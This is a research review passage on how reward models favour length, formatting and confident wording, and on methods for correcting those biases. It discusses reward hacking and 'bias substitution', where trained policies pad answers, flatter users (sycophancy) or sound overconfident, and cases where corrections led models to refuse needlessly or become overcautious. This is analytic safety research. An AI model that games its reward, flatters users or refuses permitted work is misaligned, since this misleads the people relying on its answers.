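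This is good evidence for the diagnosis, and it shows that a crude correction for length can make a reward model favor needless refusals. A finer target, with separate Easy, Normal and Hard losses for each kind of prompt, almost eliminated this side effect. It raised overall Hard accuracy by 10.2 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, compared with a drop of 1.4 points for the simpler target.

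Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the correction and to measure its success, so the gains on Hard partly reflect fitting to the test. RewardBench 2 is only a partial check, because they also consulted it when choosing their settings. The weights carried over to other sizes of Gemma 2, adding 16.0 points on Hard for the 2B model and 13.6 for the 27B, but added only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, before any retraining.

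### Editing a finished reward model

Other methods leave the training alone and change how a finished reward model computes its score. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for a direction in the reward model's internal state that corresponds to verbosity. Let h be the list of numbers that the last layer produces at the end of a response, just before the scoring layer. They average h over verbose correct answers, subtract the average over concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, which they remove from every new response:

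h_new = h − α · (p · h) · p

Subtracting α(p · h)p from h with α = 1 leaves nothing of h along p. To remove several biases, the method subtracts one such term for each of several perpendicular directions. If the scoring layer computes a weighted sum w · h, removing one direction changes the reward by −α · (p · h) · (w · p), so the reward changes only to the extent that the scoring layer used that direction. *HARVE* (2026) removes unwanted directions from w instead, which gives the same score when the scoring layer is linear and α is 1. Its experiments on eight reward models suggest that hackable features spread over several directions, so removing only one may not be enough.

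Fein and colleagues tested their edit on school math problems. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem 100 times, then took one correct and one incorrect answer, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long.

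All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested failed. An older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, did no better than chance on short correct answers but often preferred the long ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. Their edit narrowed the gap for both kinds of model without reducing accuracy on the short answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

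One of Fein and colleagues' examples of overcorrection is the 8B Llama model from Skywork-Reward-V2, although its Easy accuracy on RM-Bench is still 10 points above its Hard accuracy. In their test the short answer is already a full solution, while RM-Bench's concise versions often omit useful information. A reward model can penalize padding and still reward detail, so a result from one test may not carry over to the other. Any mistakes Llama introduced when lengthening the answers would also make the penalty for verbosity look larger than it was.

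The same kind of edit did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce the reward for agreeing with a mistaken user without harming something else, such as the reward for agreeing with a user who was right.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, try to reduce Markdown bias with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, few of which are active at once. They compared the features for 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one in Markdown and one in plain text, and switched off the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown. Across six reward models, average accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard, but fell by 5.1 on Easy and about 1 on Normal.

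They also tried a cruder method, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the model's internal state. This raised the 2024 Skywork model's Hard accuracy from 47.3% to 81.5%, but its Easy accuracy fell to 20.8% and its Normal accuracy to 54.0%. The edit destroyed most of the reward model's ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and gave it a strong preference for plain text.

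*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes the gentlest edit. The method finds individual neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks or word overlap with the prompt, and fixes each at its median value, which affects fewer than 2% of neurons. On RM-Bench, this raises Hard accuracy by 1.9 points for one reward model and lowers it by 0.8 for another. Because Hard accuracy barely changes, the edit has not removed much style bias, though the paper presents the absence of a large Easy loss as an advantage.

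### Style bias and the detection of errors

Shinoda and colleagues also tested two simple corrections for length on FsfairX, an open reward model. One subtracts a fixed penalty for each character, and the other uses regression to estimate the part of the reward that length explains and removes it. The table sets them beside the other methods:

| Method and reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
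| Patterning, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |
| Switching off Markdown features, Skywork 8B | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| Fixing neurons at their medians, FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 |
| Penalty per character, FsfairX | 88.4 → 82.4 | 75.7 → 77.1 | 49.8 → 59.6 |
| Length regression, FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 |

None of the methods changes Normal accuracy by more than 1.6 points. Length regression raises Hard accuracy by 30 points but leaves the average of Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy at 71.3%. It also leaves Hard accuracy well above Normal and Easy accuracy well below it, which is a sign of overcorrection. The methods differ mainly in how far they shift the weight on style, so a larger gain on Hard isn't necessarily a better result.

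These methods address the first premise in the argument from RM-Bench to reward hacking, that reward models score some styles higher than others. They don't address the second, that reward models score a correct answer only slightly higher than one with a subtle error. For example, before patterning, the Gemma reward model ranked 52.2% of Normal code pairs correctly, so even a perfect correction for style would have left it close to guessing on Hard code pairs.

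Fein and colleagues found a similar pattern in best-of-N selection. With 64 answers per math problem, their edit reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

### Reward models that reason before scoring

Skywork's curated data raised Normal accuracy by training reward models on better labels. The reward models in *RM-R1* (2025) take another approach, working through a problem before judging the answers. Some started from ordinary Qwen chat models, and others from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained on reasoning written by its R1 model ("R1-distilled" below).

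| Reward model | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B (2024), no reasoning | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| RM-R1 7B, from Qwen chat model | 66.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 92.6 | 79.2 | 71.7 | 59.7 |
| RM-R1 7B, R1-distilled | 64.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 85.3 | 75.9 | 73.1 | 68.1 |
| RM-R1 32B, from Qwen chat model | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 | 93.9 | 86.3 | 80.5 | 70.4 |
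| RM-R1 32B, R1-distilled | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 | 95.4 | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 |

The best 32B model beat the 2024 Skywork model by 11 points on Normal and 30 on Hard, and did no worse on Easy. It got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, an improvement the style corrections didn't produce. Most of the gain came in math and code, where a judge can solve the problem and compare results. Chat scores improved by less than 5 points, perhaps because reasoning can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know.

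Size accounts for some of the difference, since these models are four times as large as Skywork's. The two 7B models have slightly lower Normal accuracy than Skywork overall, but the distilled one is 23 points better in math. So at 7B, reasoning helped a great deal with math, hardly at all with code, and not with chat or safety. DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.2% on Hard when THU-KEG used it as a judge, higher than any of these models.

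The 8B Llama model from Skywork-Reward-V2 writes no reasoning, yet it outscores every model in the table on all three measures. *Skill-RM* (June 2026), which gives a judging language model a reusable set of evaluation procedures, lists the Skywork model's RM-Bench average as 92.8%. Skill-RM's method reached 91.5% with a 27B model but only 84.2% with a much larger one. The highest average in any of these papers is still 96.0%, from Skywork's experimental version of July 2025.

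That version added pairs from the 14 million discarded during curation, with their labels reversed. Liu, Zeng and colleagues describe the benefit as purely empirical and say they did not rigorously check those pairs. The model's 93.5% on Hard may also be higher than good judgment alone would produce. If four in five of the Hard pairs that Land and Bikel flagged were mislabeled, and the safety domain had no errors, a perfect judge would score about 91%. The estimate is rough because some flagged labels are only debatable. But with the best scores this high, a further gain of a few points could come from matching RM-Bench's labeling errors.

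## What happens when policies are trained on corrected rewards

Developers correct a reward model to train a better policy with it. The policy may then stop padding its answers, or it may find something else that the reward model overvalues. Studies from 2025 and 2026 offer evidence for both outcomes.

### Shorter answers at similar quality

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a correction on both RM-Bench and policies. BiasReducer changes only the weights of the final scoring layer, as *HARVE* does. It covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

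BiasReducer first trains a sparse autoencoder on 53,678 preference pairs and reserves one of its internal features for each item on that list. It uses text measurements, such as word counts, to train each feature to track its item. For most features, it also uses rewritten responses, such as a longer and a shorter version of the same answer, to establish which direction means "more". It then finds the direction in which the reward model's internal state tends to move as a feature increases, and subtracts λ times the weights' component along that direction. Fein and colleagues use the same kind of projection.

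Setting λ to 1 removes the reward model's dependence on the direction, and higher values reverse it. BiasReducer tries values from 0.125 to 2 and keeps the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 points. Given a new set of responses, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores, then combines up to four edits. It does not use information about which responses are correct.

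Across five reward models, average Hard accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% after further training on *RRM*-style pairs. The gain was 7.1 points in math, 11.3 in code and 18.7 in chat, where RM-Bench's labels are least reliable. The paper doesn't report Easy or Normal accuracy, so it is unclear whether the reward models became better at judging answers or only came to favor plainer ones. A second test, Arena-StyleConflict, has the same weakness because it contains only pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%.

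Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small policies with GRPO, once with an original 7B Mistral reward model and once with the edited version, keeping everything else the same. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged the answers to 100 new prompts, with instructions not to give credit for length, formatting or a confident tone.

| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
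|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting model) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting model) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training on the original reward made Qwen's answers 21% longer but barely better, as the argument from RM-Bench to reward hacking predicts. The edited reward avoided most of that growth, and the judge rated the answers slightly higher. Llama's answer quality was the same with either reward. The sycophancy figures are weaker evidence because the differences come to about four answers out of 100 for Qwen and eight for Llama.

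Best-of-N gave similar results. When the edited reward model chose among 256 answers, the average length of the chosen answer fell from 265 words to 228 for Qwen and from 267 to 225 for Llama. Quality changed by less than 0.1. The paper also says that best-of-N reduced sycophancy, but its best-of-N results cover only quality, verbosity and length.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, build the correction into the reward model's training. Their objective uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another:

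maximize I(predicted preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(predicted preference; bias feature)

Unlike a linear correlation, mutual information would also detect a preference for medium-length answers. Maximizing the first term amounts to minimizing the usual pairwise loss. For the second term, a small extra network predicts the bias feature, such as the difference in length, from the reward model's internal states for the two responses. Training discourages internal states that make this prediction easy. The reward model computes its scores from those states, so the scores can't contain more information about length than the states do.

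Li and colleagues applied this method to length, formatting and sycophancy. They report that it outperformed earlier debiasing methods and improved RLHF results on a range of benchmarks. Their tests of language models included school math (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and two chat benchmarks. However, because informative answers are usually longer, removing all information about length from a reward model may also remove some information about quality.

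### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to these results in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They argue that a policy that can no longer exploit one bias may start exploiting another, which they call bias substitution. Three of the five researchers had also worked on the verbosity edit in *One Bias After Another*.

They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using the 8B Llama reward model from Skywork-Reward-V2. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each reward per 100 tokens of response, and ran each setting with four random seeds. To measure confidence, they had the policy answer TriviaQA questions and state the probability that each answer was right.

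| | Starting model | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the policy gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

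The penalty shortened answers as intended, and MMLU, one of the tests Li and colleagues used, showed no harm. But the stronger penalty cut TriviaQA accuracy by 15 points and made stated confidence a worse guide to whether an answer was right. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so RLHF alone did not cause the damage. The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain, because the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the stronger penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

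The experiment shows harm more clearly than substitution. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy. Confidence rose by only 4 points. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty removes hedges, and that reward models score confident wording higher anyway. They did not test whether this caused the change, or whether the policy refused to answer more often.

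Sycophancy did not change significantly, although a penalty on length could have increased it. Eight language models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and the responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter. The starting model already gave up 65% of its correct answers when a user questioned them, which may have left little room for an increase.

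### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish successful debiasing from substitution or from overcorrection, in which the policy gets worse without shifting to another bias. This is because the trained policy writes different responses from the ones in the test.

Suppose a reward model gives points for length, confident wording and correctness, and a correction removes the points for length. In the test set, the three features are unrelated, so the correction looks perfect. But its effect on a policy depends on how the features are correlated in that policy's own answers. If the policy's longer answers tend to be more correct, the points for length indirectly rewarded correctness, and removing them makes the policy less correct.

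In the simplified model behind the proof, removing the length bonus changes the average of each other feature by −ρ/β, where ρ is that feature's correlation with length in the starting policy's answers. Four starting policies can then produce four outcomes:

| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
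| 0 | −0.5 | none | +0.5/β | Successful debiasing |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5/β | +0.5/β | Improvement with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5/β | −0.1/β | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | none | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are identical in every row, so the test scores are identical. Knowing the true quality of each test response wouldn't help tell the rows apart. The original proof gives length a positive correlation with confidence, so confidence falls in the two middle cases. The paper's definition of a shift is too broad because it counts any change in another bias, even an improvement. This table reverses the sign of the correlation to give the harmful version, and the proof works equally well.

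RM-Bench's Hard accuracy is a score of this kind, so BiasReducer's gain is compatible with all four rows. Comparing Hard accuracy with Easy and Normal accuracy also can't show how a particular policy will respond. Lamparth and colleagues credit RM-Bench with varying style more than other benchmarks and with checking its scores against trained policies, but that check did not compare policies before and after a correction.

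Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores, which affects how strongly the KL penalty acts. A correction that shrinks the scores can therefore make a policy less verbose just by keeping it closer to its starting model.

The theorem proves that misleading cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also doesn't apply when the test responses come from the starting policy and β is known, because a tester can then weight each response by exp(reward/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favors responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

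### What published corrections have shown

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none gave enough evidence to show that debiasing had worked. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the drop appeared only when the reviewers retested the methods. Twelve reported better policies but did not check for a stated list of other biases. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in policy quality. Failing to meet this demanding standard doesn't mean that a method caused substitution. Still, none of the 30 measured the confidence of the resulting policies.

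The retests show that a correction can reduce measured length bias and still fail in use. One retested method, a form of length regression, reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval prompts from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But that figure pools responses to different prompts, while best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models all favored shorter answers after the correction, three of them with a stronger correlation than before. On GSM8K, all five still favored longer answers after the correction, and in one case the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points. The verbosity edit from *One Bias After Another* did better, improving true quality for four of the five reward models.

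For future work, Lamparth and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- use the corrected reward in best-of-N or a short training run, and measure the change in real quality;
- measure biases that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy;
- report the spread of reward scores before and after the correction;
- repeat the test with at least two starting policies from different model families.

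When a correction lowers quality, they also suggest trying weaker versions of it. If a weaker version helps, the original was too strong, and if none does, the correction probably removed something useful. Even if all the results were good, they would rule out substitution only among the biases the researchers measured.

### How strong the challenge is

The GRPO experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, as its authors acknowledge. The choice of reward model is a bigger problem. Fein and colleagues had already found signs of overcorrection in this Skywork model, and Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result the same way. By their definition, a correction must reduce the reward model's dependence on length. If the model already disfavored length, a further penalty would increase that dependence.

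On these training prompts, the reward model seemed to favor length a little, since answers grew from 192 tokens to 204 without a penalty. The weaker penalty brought them back to 188, about where they started, and the fall in TriviaQA accuracy at that strength was within the margin of error. Only the stronger penalty did clear damage, and it pushed answers well below their original length. Four seeds may be too few to detect a small harm from the weaker penalty. But the experiment is better evidence about penalizing length too heavily than about removing a length bias accurately.

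Other evidence makes the general concern more plausible. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study by Yuchun Miao and colleagues that used a similar length penalty with three larger policies and a different reward model. The policies still got worse late in training, apparently because they became too cautious and refused too often. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an audit of the same Skywork model by Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy, who tested 17 features while holding length constant. The reward model favored 10 of these that a strong language model judged undesirable, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. A policy that can no longer gain reward from length could still exploit these features.

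BiasReducer's policy tests meet several of the recommendations by using both best-of-N and GRPO, including policies from two model families, and reporting length and sycophancy. The paper doesn't report the spread of scores, but a smaller spread can't fully explain the results. It would weaken optimization, which would only have kept Llama close to its starting model, but Llama became less verbose than that model.

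The tests leave out the two measurements that revealed the damage in the length-penalty experiment. Liu, Miao and colleagues relied on a language model's ratings of quality and did not test the trained policies on questions with known answers. They asked the same model to flag unsupported confidence but don't report how often it did. They edited only one reward model for these tests, the one with the largest gain on Arena-StyleConflict, so the other four might not have produced such good policies.
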